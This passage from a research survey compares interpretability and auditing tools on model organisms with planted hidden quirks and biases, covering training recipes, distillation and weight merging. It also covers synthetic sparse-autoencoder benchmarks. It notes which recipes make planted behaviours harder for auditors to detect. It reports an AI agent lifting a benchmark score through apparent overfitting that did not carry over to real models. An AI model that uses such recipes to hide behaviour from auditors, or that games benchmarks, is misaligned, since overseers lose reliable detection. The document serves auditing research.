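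Single-model tools may still benefit from the trace. The shift is present in every activation they read, and a tool that has learned from many examples, such as an activation oracle, might detect something that Patchscope misses. One test would be to remove the shift from an organism while the tool is running and see whether the tool's score falls more than it does when a random direction is removed. The ablation experiment removed the shift but measured how well the model predicted text, not how well any tool performed. Until someone runs such a test, it is reasonable to suspect that a single-model tool's win on a narrowly trained organism depends on the trace, but ADL's success doesn't establish this.

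Diff Mining is a black-box tool that uses only output scores, and it beat ADL, so ADL's success doesn't show that activations contain information missing from the outputs. Minder and colleagues had already found a hint of this when the tokens they decoded became more relevant at deeper layers and were most relevant at the last one, just before the output. The agents limited to prompting saw only finished answers. A word whose probability has risen from one in a million to one in ten thousand will hardly ever appear in an answer, but the increase is obvious in the scores. Much of ADL's advantage over prompting may therefore come from comparing two models on unrelated text, and a baseline that did the same with outputs would have been much harder to beat. So narrow fine-tuning can make some black-box tools, as well as white-box ones, look better than they are.

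Researchers have continued to develop tools on the same kinds of organism. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested a relative of the sparse autoencoder on ten organisms of the same four types. The tool is designed to find features that differ between two models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* used taboo and emergent-misalignment models because their narrow, known objectives provide a clear right answer. Its tool identified the secret word for most of the taboo models but did worse than ADL on emergent misalignment overall. These comparisons can still help rank tools that all have access to both models, but they provide little evidence about how much any of the tools would add on a model whose training covered many subjects.

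## Whether the training recipe decides which tools succeed

Minder and colleagues made planted behaviors harder to read by diluting the training data, but this also weakened the behavior in some models. To isolate the effect of the recipe, researchers need organisms that show the same behavior equally often and differ only in how the builders planted it. Szablewski and colleagues built such a collection for *The Model Organism Lottery*, training 61 organisms directly and another 96 on the replies of other models.

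### One behavior planted seven ways

Each organism has one of three harmless behaviors. It states false facts about baking cakes (for example, that the oven should be at 450°F), favors Italian dishes when discussing food, or brings up submarines in military contexts. The starting models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, are small, with about 1 billion parameters each. OLMo's developers have published all of its training data.

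Three of the training methods were transcript distillation, synthetic document fine-tuning, and direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Szablewski and colleagues created six recipes by applying each of these three methods to a finished model, once with the quirk data alone and once with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in.

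The remaining recipe, integrated training, has no separate fine-tuning step. OLMo's own training included a DPO stage with about 378,000 preference pairs. Szablewski and colleagues took the model from before that stage, changed or added less than 2.5% of the pairs, and ran the stage again. For Italian food, they had a language model rewrite the preferred replies to food prompts. For cakes, they generated new pairs whose replies differed only in one false fact. The result approximates a model whose ordinary training data happened to favor the quirk. The Gemma version is a looser approximation because they added OLMo's preference training to an already finished model.

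### Matching how often the behavior appears

An organism that mentions submarines in every reply is probably easier to read than one that rarely does, whatever the recipe. Sheshadri and colleagues compared recipes in *AuditBench* without controlling for this. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until the organisms in each family showed the behavior about equally often on one set of relevant prompts. They then measured the final rates on 435 other relevant prompts, with a language model judging the replies. These are the rates for the OLMo organisms in the main comparison:

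| Behavior | Before planting | Integrated training | Other recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False cake facts | 3.2% | 30.6% | 23.4–30.6% |
| Italian food | 3.0% | 11.5% | 9.2–14.5% |
| Submarines | 20.7% | 80.5% | 74.9–77.5% |

Szablewski and colleagues report that all the organisms came within 6 percentage points of the integrated one, except the OLMo cake organisms made from synthetic documents, which were 6 to 7 points lower. Some gaps were larger in side experiments, reaching almost 10 points when the team repeated the cake training with the data in a different order.

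They also checked that the behavior rarely appeared on unrelated prompts, where the average rate was 0.14%. As a black-box baseline, a language model read ordinary replies to such prompts and tried to guess the quirk. It almost never could, except with the OLMo submarine models made from synthetic documents, so the main results leave out submarine models of that type. Because the baseline scored near the minimum for all the other organisms, any difference in a tool's score between recipes is also a difference in its advantage over the baseline. The baseline is weak, though, because the investigator couldn't ask about food or armies.

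Organisms matched on a single rate can also behave differently, as Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge. For example, two cake organisms could both give false advice in 30% of replies, while one always repeats the claim about oven temperature and the other uses all eight false facts.

### How far the scores spread

The main comparison used activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for differences in how a model represents information at different layers. All four tools used the differences in activations between each model and its version from before the preference training.

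The logit-lens results show how much the recipe matters. The scores below are the share of probability that the lens gave to words related to the quirk, at whichever of three layers worked best for each OLMo organism:

| Recipe | Cake facts | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated training | 0.20% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| DPO, unmixed | 0.07% | 0.88% | 20.8% |
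| Transcripts, mixed | 0.01% | 0.10% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 0.04% | 0.09% | 68.7% |
| Synthetic documents, mixed | 2.1% | 0.12% | left out |
| Synthetic documents, unmixed | 2.4% | 0.04% | left out |

The submarine organism trained on unmixed transcripts scored 20 times as high as the integrated one, although it mentioned submarines slightly less often. Training on synthetic documents gave by far the highest scores for cake facts but some of the lowest for Italian food, so the ranking of recipes for one behavior is a poor guide to their ranking for another. Many of the smallest scores are indistinguishable from noise, which Szablewski and colleagues estimated by having the judge for one behavior score organisms with a different behavior.

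Integrated training was more consistent, giving the lowest or second-lowest score, or close to it, for activation oracles and for steering in every family. The investigator using an oracle identified the quirk in 10.8% of attempts on integrated organisms, compared with 41.1% for directly trained organisms overall. The clearest exception, shown in the table, is Italian food, where the integrated organism has the highest logit-lens score. But that score comes from a middle layer, where Szablewski and colleagues found almost no signal above the noise, so it is weak evidence.

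Changing the starting model sometimes changed the ranking of the tools, and so did planting the submarine behavior with newly generated data, which generally made the behavior harder to read. Reshuffling the training data had little effect, which suggests that the differences between recipes aren't just chance variation between training runs. But the researchers tested reshuffling only on the cake organisms, which most tools had trouble reading anyway.

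### Mixing in unrelated data

Mixing had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo, it lowered the score substantially in two, raised it substantially in two, and made little difference in four. Logit-lens scores fell more often than they rose, but many were too close to the noise to compare.

This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' finding that even a small amount of unrelated text weakened the trace. One possible reason is that Minder's team trained their false-fact organisms on 40,000 documents, whereas Szablewski and colleagues needed only 960 unmixed documents to reach their target rate for OLMo's cake facts. Lighter training may leave a smaller constant bias for the extra text to remove.

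Matching the rate of behavior may also offset the effect of mixing. The OLMo cake organism made with mixed DPO was trained on 13,504 examples, half of them about the quirk, while the unmixed one was trained on 2,688. The mixed organism therefore got about two and a half times as much quirk data. Not every pair differs this way, but builders can't expect mixing to hide a behavior if they also train harder on it. The dataset used for mixing in the transcript and DPO recipes also contained about 36% duplicates, so it was less varied than the researchers intended.

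### Organisms that learn from other organisms

Szablewski and colleagues also trained student models on the organisms' replies. Each student started as an ordinary model of the other architecture, so a Gemma student learned from an OLMo teacher and vice versa. They did this to rule out subliminal learning, in which a trait passes between closely related models through seemingly unrelated data. They also matched how often each student showed the behavior to its teacher's rate.

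| Organisms | Attempts in which the oracle's investigator identified the quirk |
|---|---|
| All directly trained organisms | 41.1% |
| Integrated organisms only | 10.8% |
| Students of all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained with DPO after the fact | 6.0% |
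| Students of integrated teachers | 4.8% |

These students complicate the artifact view because they were also narrowly fine-tuned, yet they were much harder to interpret than the organisms they learned from. Half of them trained only on replies to prompts about the quirk's subject, which should encourage the kind of constant bias that Minder and colleagues described.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training data was written in an unnatural style, whereas a teacher expresses the quirk in its usual style. The quirk's rarity might also matter. The researchers kept replies that lacked the quirk, so students in the Italian-food family would have seen the preference in only about a tenth of the replies on that subject. Neither explanation fully accounts for why students of transcript-trained teachers were about five times as readable as students of DPO-trained ones. Something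 about the teacher's training recipe seems to carry over through its replies.

When the teacher was only prompted to show the behavior, its students were also fairly easy to read, but they showed the quirk more often on unrelated prompts, so the comparison is less clean. Distillation alone therefore doesn't guarantee an unreadable organism. Its main attraction is that it takes less compute. An integrated training run took about four hours on four H100 chips, while ordinary fine-tuning took about half an hour on a single A100.

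### Weaker readings without the original model

Most of the successes depended on comparison with the original model. When the logit lens was applied to an OLMo organism's own activations, quirk-related words always got less than 0.1% of the probability. Activation oracles also did worse without the original, and the differences between recipes changed. For Italian food, for example, their accuracy varied widely between recipes with the original but was roughly the same without it. So a recipe that makes an organism easy to read by comparison with the original may not help someone who lacks that model.

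SAEs produced little usable signal. The researchers tested one existing SAE with about 16,000 features on 12 Gemma organisms, counting how many of the most active features had descriptions related to the quirk. With unrelated prompts, only one organism scored above the 5.7% noise threshold, at 6.2%. Prompts about the military brought out submarine features in all five organisms in the submarine family, but an investigator would need to know to try that subject. When the researchers didn't subtract the original model's activations, the ordinary Gemma model also passed the threshold on these prompts.

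This failure doesn't show that a better SAE would fail, because the test used one small dictionary at one layer, with labels that other people had already generated. The noise thresholds were also imprecise, since each came from only seven control scores.

### When training damages the rest of the model

Two model organisms can show a quirk equally often even if one has become much worse at everything else. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from June 2026, argues for more natural organisms. According to Wang and colleagues, it found that many released organisms followed instructions less well and had less coherent preferences than the models they came from.

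Wang and colleagues propose checking organisms for this kind of damage as well as for the planted behavior:

| Property | How they measure it | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behavior | How often it appears with its trigger present, and with the trigger removed | Often, then rarely |
| Knowledge | MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | Same as the original |
| Chat quality | MT-Bench, in which a language model grades replies | Same as the original |
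| Natural reasoning | Whether a judge can tell the organism's written math reasoning from the original's | 50%, or chance |
| Natural activations | Share of tokens decoded from the average activation difference that relate to the behavior | 0% |

A review of 11 earlier projects found that all had measured the planted behavior, but only a few had even partly measured chat quality. Chat-quality checks can reveal damage that a basic coherence test misses. The Italian-food model organism trained on mixed transcripts passed Szablewski and colleagues' coherence test but scored 3.8 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.3 for the original OLMo model. Duplicates in the mixed-in data may have contributed to the lower score.

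To see whether such damage is avoidable, Wang and colleagues retrained 80 organisms from Pando, a testbed that Zhong and colleagues released in 2026. These organisms follow a hidden rule when answering yes or no to a question, such as whether to buy a car. The released versions had learned through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. Wang and colleagues planted the same rules with DPO and required at least 95% accuracy on each. Averaged over all 80:

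| Measure | Original model | Released organisms | Retrained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.6% | 55.6% | 56.3% |
| MT-Bench | 7.5 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| Judge's accuracy at recognizing the organism's reasoning | 50% | 77% | 55% |

In one example, a released organism gave no reason when asked to explain its decision. This would handicap an investigator who relies on questioning, even though the organism follows its rule.

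### Better-preserved models are easier to read with the logit lens

Wang and colleagues ran nine methods, including two baselines that used no information from inside the model, on both the damaged and the retrained versions of the Pando organisms. The logit lens tended to improve more at helping an agent recover the rule when retraining had restored more of an organism's knowledge and chat quality. Together, the four validation scores explained 25% of the variation in the lens's improvement beyond what the complexity of the decision tree explained. This is the opposite of what we might expect, since the damaged organisms are the ones with something visibly wrong to find.

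One organism's rule mostly amounted to rejecting BMWs and accepting Toyotas. When the organism rejected a BMW, the brand name's average rank among the words that the lens decoded was about 23 before retraining and about 8 after. The agent found a rule based only on price in four of five attempts with the released version. With the retrained version, it found a rule that included the brand in four of five attempts. The agent's average accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.76.

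This finding is mainly about the logit lens. Of the other eight methods, only a circuit-tracing tool had a statistically significant relationship with the validation scores, and that relationship depended on individual organisms.

Wang and colleagues also found a much broader correlation that probably reflects the simplicity of the planted rules, not the organisms' abilities. Across the released organisms, nearly every method worked better on models with higher MMLU and MT-Bench scores. So did an agent that saw only ten examples of the organism's answers and had no access to the organism, so the organism's abilities couldn't have helped it. Simple rules are probably both easier to guess and less damaging to plant, and the correlations largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for how simple each rule was. The retraining result avoids this problem because it compares two organisms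 with the same rule.

The logit-lens effect also appeared in 19 of the OLMo organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*. Wang and colleagues ranked them by MMLU score, by MT-Bench score, and by how readable they were to the logit lens, after removing the average differences between the three behaviors. Readability had a rank correlation of +0.76 with MMLU and +0.61 with MT-Bench, where +1 would mean identical rankings. The strong correlations appeared only when the lens was used without the original model. When the lens used the activation difference, the correlation with MMLU was +0.16. For activation oracles, it was slightly negative with or without the original model.

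There are two reasons to be cautious about the +0.76. First, it mostly reflects a split between training methods. The nine DPO organisms usually had both higher MMLU scores and higher logit-lens scores than the ten trained by supervised fine-tuning, and DPO could have caused both without one affecting the other. Second, the logit-lens scores were tiny, with less than 0.1% of the probability on relevant words even in the most readable submarine organism. Some of those words, such as "ships", were general enough that a model without the quirk might also produce them. The Pando result is better evidence because every organism there switched from supervised fine-tuning to DPO, so a split between the two methods can't explain it.

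### Biased doctors and their auditors

Wang and colleagues then built organisms with a more realistic problem, starting from Llama 3.1 8B. Each organism answers multiple-choice medical questions and, regardless of the evidence, shows one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. The researchers trained the organisms only on their choice of answer, not on their written reasoning. Of 603 trained versions, 163 showed the bias often enough with the relevant patients and rarely enough with others.

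DPO again did less damage than supervised fine-tuning, with its organisms keeping 10 to 17 percentage points more of the original model's accuracy on ordinary medical questions. Mixing in chat data made the organisms' reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's in all six comparisons. In one case, the organisms picked up the chat data's heavy formatting and used bullet points in 11.1% of their reasoning, compared with 1.5% for the original model. The organisms also had almost no activation trace for mixing to remove, perhaps because they had trained on answer choices rather than long texts about one subject. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against routinely mixing in chat data.

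They instead recommend moving the organism's weights part of the way back toward the original's:

W_merged = (1 − q) W_original + q W_trained

Setting q = 1 leaves the organism unchanged, and q = 0 restores the original model. In one organism biased by age, reducing q to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before. Lower values continued to restore medical accuracy, but at 0.6 and below the bias became too weak to count. Merged organisms had the best average validation scores for all three biases, but they improved on DPO alone by at most 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

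An AI auditor then tried to identify each bias. It knew that the organism was a medical model that might be biased, saw ten of its answers, and could send it further prompts. Recovery depended heavily on whether the organism mentioned the patient's group in its reasoning:

| Bias | Biased answers whose reasoning used the patient's group | Success with questioning |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 79% | Highest |
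| Gender | 44% | Middle |
| Age | 9% | Lowest |

White-box tools didn't make up for what questioning missed. The Jacobian lens, an SAE and steering toward honesty all helped with the race bias, which was already the easiest to find. Steering lowered the average score on the age bias by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5. In one audit, the steered model invented a prescription for lithium, and the auditor pursued a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium and never tested age. Without white-box tools, the auditor used only 3.4 of its 15 turns on average, so a more persistent auditor might have done better by questioning alone.

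Wang and colleagues conclude that validation scores predict how well an audit will go, but their evidence is weak. The Jacobian lens revealed more in race-biased organisms with better medical accuracy (correlation +0.49) but less in gender-biased organisms with better chat quality (−0.40). Only one of 60 correlations with the auditor's final scores remained significant after correction. The researchers corrected for five tests at a time, so across the 12 groups there would be nearly an even chance of at least one false positive if the groups were independent.

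### Damage can push the result either way

Damage changes a tool's measured advantage when it affects the tool and questioning unequally, as in this invented example:

| Organism | White-box tool | Questioning | Tool's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Can't explain its answers | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Has harder-to-read activations | 30 | 40 | −10 |

Two model organisms could show the planted behavior at the same rate and still give misleading results about the same tool. The one that can't explain its own behavior makes the tool look three times as useful as it is, while the one with harder-to-read activations makes it look worse than useless.

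There is some evidence for each kind of error. In the silent Pando organism, the damage handicaps questioning, and the clinical audits confirm how much questioning depends on what a model writes. But when Wang and colleagues tested a black-box method that made the Pando organisms begin an explanation, the method's improvement after retraining wasn't related to how much damage the retraining had repaired. The evidence that damage can handicap a white-box tool is stronger, though it comes almost entirely from the logit lens.

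A recipe can also favor one white-box tool over another. In the results of Szablewski and colleagues, the integrated submarine organism was the hardest of its family to read with the logit lens when the original model was available for comparison. Without the original, it had the highest score, 0.08%. The organism trained on unmixed transcripts, which was by far the easiest to read when compared with the original, scored 0.02% without it. These scores are too small and uncertain to establish a reversal, but they don't support the idea that some organisms are easy for every tool.

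The artifact view is therefore too broad when stated as "testbeds favor elaborate tools." Narrow fine-tuning can strengthen the signal one tool relies on, weaken the signal another relies on, and make the model worse at answering questions. Which effect dominates depends on the training recipe and on whether the investigator has the original model.

Which tools succeed may also depend on the behavior and the size of the model. Szablewski and colleagues think their models are probably too small for sophisticated behaviors, and a model that likes Italian food has no reason to hide it. They also changed only one stage of training. They expect behaviors planted earlier to be even harder to detect, because the signal would be more spread out and entangled with everything else the model learns, but they haven't tested this.

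## How clean synthetic features match a method's own assumptions

A model organism is still a language model, so most of what is inside it came from ordinary training. In synthetic tests of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), by contrast, the researcher invents everything, including what the features are like. These features are usually exactly the kind that SAEs are designed to find.

### One formula for the data and the method

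SynthSAEBench, the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, produces each activation x with a formula that is standard in SAE research:

x = c₁f₁ + … + c_N f_N + b, where cᵢ = sᵢ · max(0, μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ)

Each fᵢ is a feature direction of length 1, and b is a constant offset. The switch sᵢ is 1 if feature i is active in the sample and 0 otherwise, and nearly all switches are 0. The strength of an active feature varies around its mean μᵢ, with spread σᵢ and normally distributed noise εᵢ.

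An SAE consists of units called latents, each with a learned direction w. An encoder computes how strongly each latent fires, and a decoder adds up the directions at those strengths:

z = g(Vx + a)

x̂ = z₁w₁ + … + z_M w_M + d

Training sets V, a, d and the directions w, while g is a simple fixed rule that turns many of the strengths into zeros. In the standard version, training minimizes the average of

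‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + … + z_M)

where λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes active latents. The decoder's formula is the data's formula with different letters. With enough latents, some setting of the decoder is therefore exactly right for the synthetic data, which nobody can promise for a real model.

Many toy experiments also use independent features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that SAE researchers often use fewer than ten such features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) started with a test of this kind, using four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. One feature was active in 25% of samples and the others in 5% each, always with a strength of 1. An SAE with four latents, trained on 100 million samples, recovered all four perfectly.

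The researchers then let one of the rarer features appear only when the common one was also active, without changing how often it appeared. The SAE now got those two features wrong, though it still recovered the other two.

### Why the sparser answer can be the wrong one

A smaller example with two features, a parent p and a child c, shows what happened. The parent might be "starts with S" and the child the word "short". The features are at right angles, and both have length and strength 1. The parent appears alone in 30% of samples and with the child in 10%. Neither appears in the rest, so the child never appears without its parent.

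An SAE with two latents could learn the true directions, p and c. It could also learn p and p + c, with one latent that fires for "parent without child" and another that fires for "parent plus child". Both pairs reconstruct every sample exactly, but they need different numbers of active latents:

| Sample | How often | Active latents, true pair | Active latents, wrong pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 60% | 0 | 0 |
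| Parent alone | 30% | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 10% | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The wrong pair has the lower loss for any positive λ. Many SAEs force every learned direction to have length 1, which makes the difference in loss smaller. The combined latent then has to fire at a strength of √2, so the average total strength is about 0.44, still less than 0.5.

Now suppose the two features still appear 40% and 10% of the time, but independently. The child is then alone in 6% of samples. The wrong pair can't reproduce those samples, because writing c as (p + c) − p requires a negative strength, which an SAE doesn't allow. Its closest approximation fires the combined latent at half strength, which leaves half of the child's squared length unexplained. Other pairs reconstruct everything, but they need more active latents than the true pair. As long as the penalty is light, the true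 pair is very nearly the best available.

So a test with independent features rewards the SAE for sparsity when the sparse answer is also the true one. With parent and child features, sparsity can instead favor a wrong answer, a failure that Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption. They prove that absorption can happen gradually. If the child's latent takes over a fraction δ of the parent's direction, reconstruction remains perfect and the total strength in the example is 0.5 − 0.1δ, so any increase in absorption lowers the loss. The proof covers only SAEs of this form, but the SAE in their toy experiment learned the absorbed solution through ordinary training.

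The pattern does not require a perfectly rigid hierarchy either. When the parent's strength varied, its latent fired only weakly alongside the child's. It fired at 0.22 when the parent's true strength was 1.00, at 0.12 when the true strength was 0.90, and not at all at 0.75. A weaker version of the same pattern appeared when the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time.

Absorption also occurs in SAEs trained on real language models. In an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, one latent seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not activate on "short". Instead, a latent for the word "short" activated and contributed some of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed that component, the "short" latent no longer affected the model's ability to name the first letter. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, although their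 measurements all come from one task, naming first letters.

Once researchers know about absorption, they can design an SAE to avoid it and a toy model to show that the design works. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does both. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct each activation several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger groups that contain it. The small group has too few latents to give every child feature its own, so it tends to learn general concepts and keep them active. In a toy model with parent and child features, the ordinary SAE absorbed the parents, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the true features. This is useful evidence that the design works as intended, but the test included only absorption, a problem the designers already knew about.

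### The shapes that different encoders can find

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, give a more general account of why a design does well on some data and badly on other data. The encoder first computes a raw strength for every latent and then applies the rule g. Hindupur and colleagues show that for common designs this rule is, or is built from, a projection, meaning that it replaces the raw strengths v with the nearest point in some allowed set S:

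g(v) = the point π in S that minimizes ‖π − v‖²

Suppose the raw strengths are (3, −1, 0.5). A ReLU encoder allows any nonnegative strengths, so it returns (3, 0, 0.5). A TopK encoder also allows at most k active latents, so with k = 1 it returns (3, 0, 0). The set of strengths an encoder allows determines which region of activation space can activate a latent, and a latent can match a concept only if that region has the right shape for it.

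| Design | Allowed strengths | Where a latent fires | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | None negative | On one side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary separates from the others |
| JumpReLU | As ReLU, with small values set to zero | On one side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary separates from the others |
| TopK | None negative, at most k above zero | Within a range of angles | Those separated by angle, all with the same number of dimensions |
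| SpaDE | None negative, all adding up to 1 | Near a learned point | Those separated by distance |

Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, which measures how far an activation is from each of a set of learned points and projects those distances onto strengths that add up to 1. It can use few latents for one activation and many for another.

Hindupur and colleagues tested the theory on data that break the assumptions. One dataset had clusters of points in two dimensions, each standing for a concept. A straight line could separate each cluster far from the center from the others, but not the clusters near the center. The researchers scored each latent by its F1 as a detector of a concept. F1 combines the share of the latent's detections that are correct with the share of the concept's appearances it detects, and a perfect detector scores 1. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored 1 on a cluster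 that a line could separate, and never more than 0.5 on one that it couldn't. TopK did somewhat poorly on both, and SpaDE scored 1 on both.

Hindupur and colleagues also tested concepts that take up different numbers of dimensions, using five clusters in 128-dimensional space that spread out in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only once k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, so any single k was too small for some clusters or larger than necessary for others. The other three designs explained over 80% of the variance for nearly all the clusters across a range of settings, because they could use more latents for concepts with more dimensions.

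These results match what the theory predicted, and they are good evidence that an SAE's design limits what it can find. They are weaker evidence for SpaDE. A design that detects points near a learned center should do well on clusters, and in all of these datasets each sample belongs to only one concept. In SynthSAEBench, a typical sample is a sum of about 34 features, so two samples that share a feature could be far apart because of their other features. SpaDE's advantage might well disappear there, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test SpaDE.

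Hindupur and colleagues also tried more natural data. They trained small language models on an artificial English-like grammar, where SpaDE had latents that detected parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, SpaDE had perfect detectors for four of ten image classes, including French horns and gas pumps. These activations came from trained models, but the labels still put each word or picture in exactly one category. Hindupur and colleagues say they studied only mutually exclusive concepts, and they don't claim that SpaDE is best in general.

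Researchers can't avoid the problem simply by choosing whichever SAE fits the activations best, as Squires and Ravikumar (2026) show in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*. In their simplest example, an activation has only two possible values, u and v, and each occurs half the time. There could be two equally common concepts, one that always produces u and one that always produces v. There could also be one concept that is present three-quarters of the time and produces u in two cases out of three and v otherwise, and another, present the rest of the time, that always produces v. Both explanations predict the same activations. But when the value is v, we know which concept is present under the first explanation, while under the second the two concepts are equally likely.

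We can judge whether a method has found the right features only by assuming something about how concepts produce activations. Researchers build synthetic data so that one such assumption is true, but nobody knows which assumption is true of a real model.

### A larger and less convenient synthetic model

SynthSAEBench is an attempt to make synthetic data less clean while keeping the true features known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that its 16,384 feature directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. About two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which siblings are never active together and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. Some features are active in up to 40% of samples and others in as few as 0.05%.

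The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for real models probably also have far fewer latents than the model has features. Training one takes less than 20 minutes on one H100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report the scores below for SAEs with an average of 25 or 20 active latents per sample. The direction score is the average cosine similarity between each learned direction and the true direction it is paired with, where 1 is a perfect match.

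| Design | F1, 25 active | F1, 20 active | Direction, 25 active | Direction, 20 active | Variance explained, 25 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.879 | 0.860 | 0.793 | 0.746 | 77.9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.743 | 79.5% |
| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.818 | 0.757 | 0.753 | 79.2% |
| Standard | 0.556 | 0.578 | 0.604 | 0.583 | 76.5% |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.446 | 0.444 | 0.693 | 0.675 | 83.5% |

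(BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents instead of the number in each sample.)

Even the best SAE scored below logistic regression, which was trained on labels and reached an F1 of 0.974. The Matryoshka SAE's lead over the other designs depends on the number of active latents. With 25, it is ahead of JumpReLU by 0.147 in F1, but with 20 the gap is 0.036, and BatchTopK has the better direction score. Users can choose the setting that suits their SAE, so comparing each design at its best is fairer, and this gives 0.879 against 0.824.

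A Matryoshka SAE is designed for hierarchies, and most of the features in the benchmark belong to one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same general ranking when they varied how strongly features were correlated, how often they appeared, and how deep the hierarchies were. But deeper hierarchies add more of the structure that the Matryoshka SAE was designed for. A version of the benchmark with no hierarchy would show how much of the Matryoshka SAE's lead comes from the choice to include it.

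The Matching Pursuit SAE has the best reconstruction in the table and the worst F1. It picks latents one at a time, each time finding the direction that best matches the activation, subtracting that part, and repeating the search on the remainder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions to make them overlap more. Reconstruction got worse for the other designs but better for Matching Pursuit, even as its learned features became less accurate. When directions overlap a lot, one of them will usually point toward the remainder by accident, and a step-by-step search can take advantage of that.

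This failure would be hard to recognize on a real model, where researchers can measure the reconstruction but not the match with the true features. Korznikov and colleagues also found good reconstruction with poor feature recovery in simpler synthetic data, where three of four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the designs of SAEs must be part of the reason they disappoint on real models, because SAEs also fall short when the features are linear by construction. People often suspect that the features in real models aren't linear directions, and this could make the results worse still.

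### Whether synthetic results carry over

SynthSAEBench reproduces fairly specific patterns seen in language models. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct real activations well but do poorly on other tests, JumpReLU and BatchTopK perform about equally well, and logistic regression beats SAEs. Allowing more active latents makes an SAE detect a feature more often when it is present, but also produces more false alarms. It would be surprising if a benchmark matched all of these patterns by luck, but its builders already knew them, and they say that nobody knows how to set the number of features or the amount of hierarchy to match a real model.

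Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, comes closer to predicting something new. Zhang studied when an SAE merges a family of concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, into a single "fruit" latent. Suppose k of the children are active and each has some detail of size α that the shared direction lacks. Separate latents cost kλ in sparsity penalties. A shared latent costs only λ, but leaves an error of kα². The costs are equal when

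λ = α²k/(k − 1)

and above that threshold merging is cheaper. With α = 1, the threshold is 2 for two active children and 1.5 for three, so larger families should merge more easily.

Zhang looked for a consequence of this in SAEs trained on Pythia-160m, a small language model, using families of words from the WordNet dictionary. The gap between parent and child directions followed the predicted order, with partial correlations of −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. Zhang picked the exact statistic by looking at these families, then tested it unchanged on new ones. The correlations there were −0.61 and −0.91, well outside what families of randomly chosen words produced. The experiment tested the order in which families merge, not the threshold itself, and used a single small model. Still, Zhang's measure could have failed on the new families, which makes this the sort of evidence that synthetic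 reasoning needs.

Synthetic data can also be used to check other measurements. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* used SynthSAEBench's known features to test the metrics that researchers apply to real models, and found that one tracked true recovery while two did not.

A less encouraging case comes from one of the benchmark's own creators. Chanin (2026), in *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to raise the scores on SynthSAEBench and left it running overnight. By morning the F1 had gone from 0.88 to 0.95. After another day and a few hints it was 0.97, level with logistic regression, and the direction score had risen from 0.78 to 0.84. (The ceiling is probably not much higher. A decoder with 4,096 latents that received the true feature strengths reached only about 0.87.)

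One of the main improvements was an encoder that refines its first guess in a few steps, which Claude adapted from a 2010 paper on a related problem. With more than three steps, the SAE explained more variance but stopped tracking the true features well, much like Matching Pursuit. The version that worked best on the benchmark seemed to break on real language models, and the effect of gentler versions was too small to distinguish from noise.

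Chanin suspects that some of the gains came from overfitting to this one synthetic model, and planned to build a set of models with different properties. Such overfitting is likely because researchers will try hundreds of ideas on the synthetic model and only a few on real ones. A synthetic run takes 20 minutes, while a proper test of one change on real models can easily cost more than $1,000 in computing. A commenter on Chanin's post had done the same experiment and reached an F1 of 0.989 with a different trick, also without testing it on a language model.

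### Concepts that aren't single directions

The features in SynthSAEBench have hierarchy, correlations and overlap, but each is still one fixed direction. Some concepts in language models aren't single directions. The days of the week, for instance, can form a circle in a two-dimensional plane, with the days in order. Bhalla, Fel and Rager (2026) study such curved shapes, called manifolds, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*

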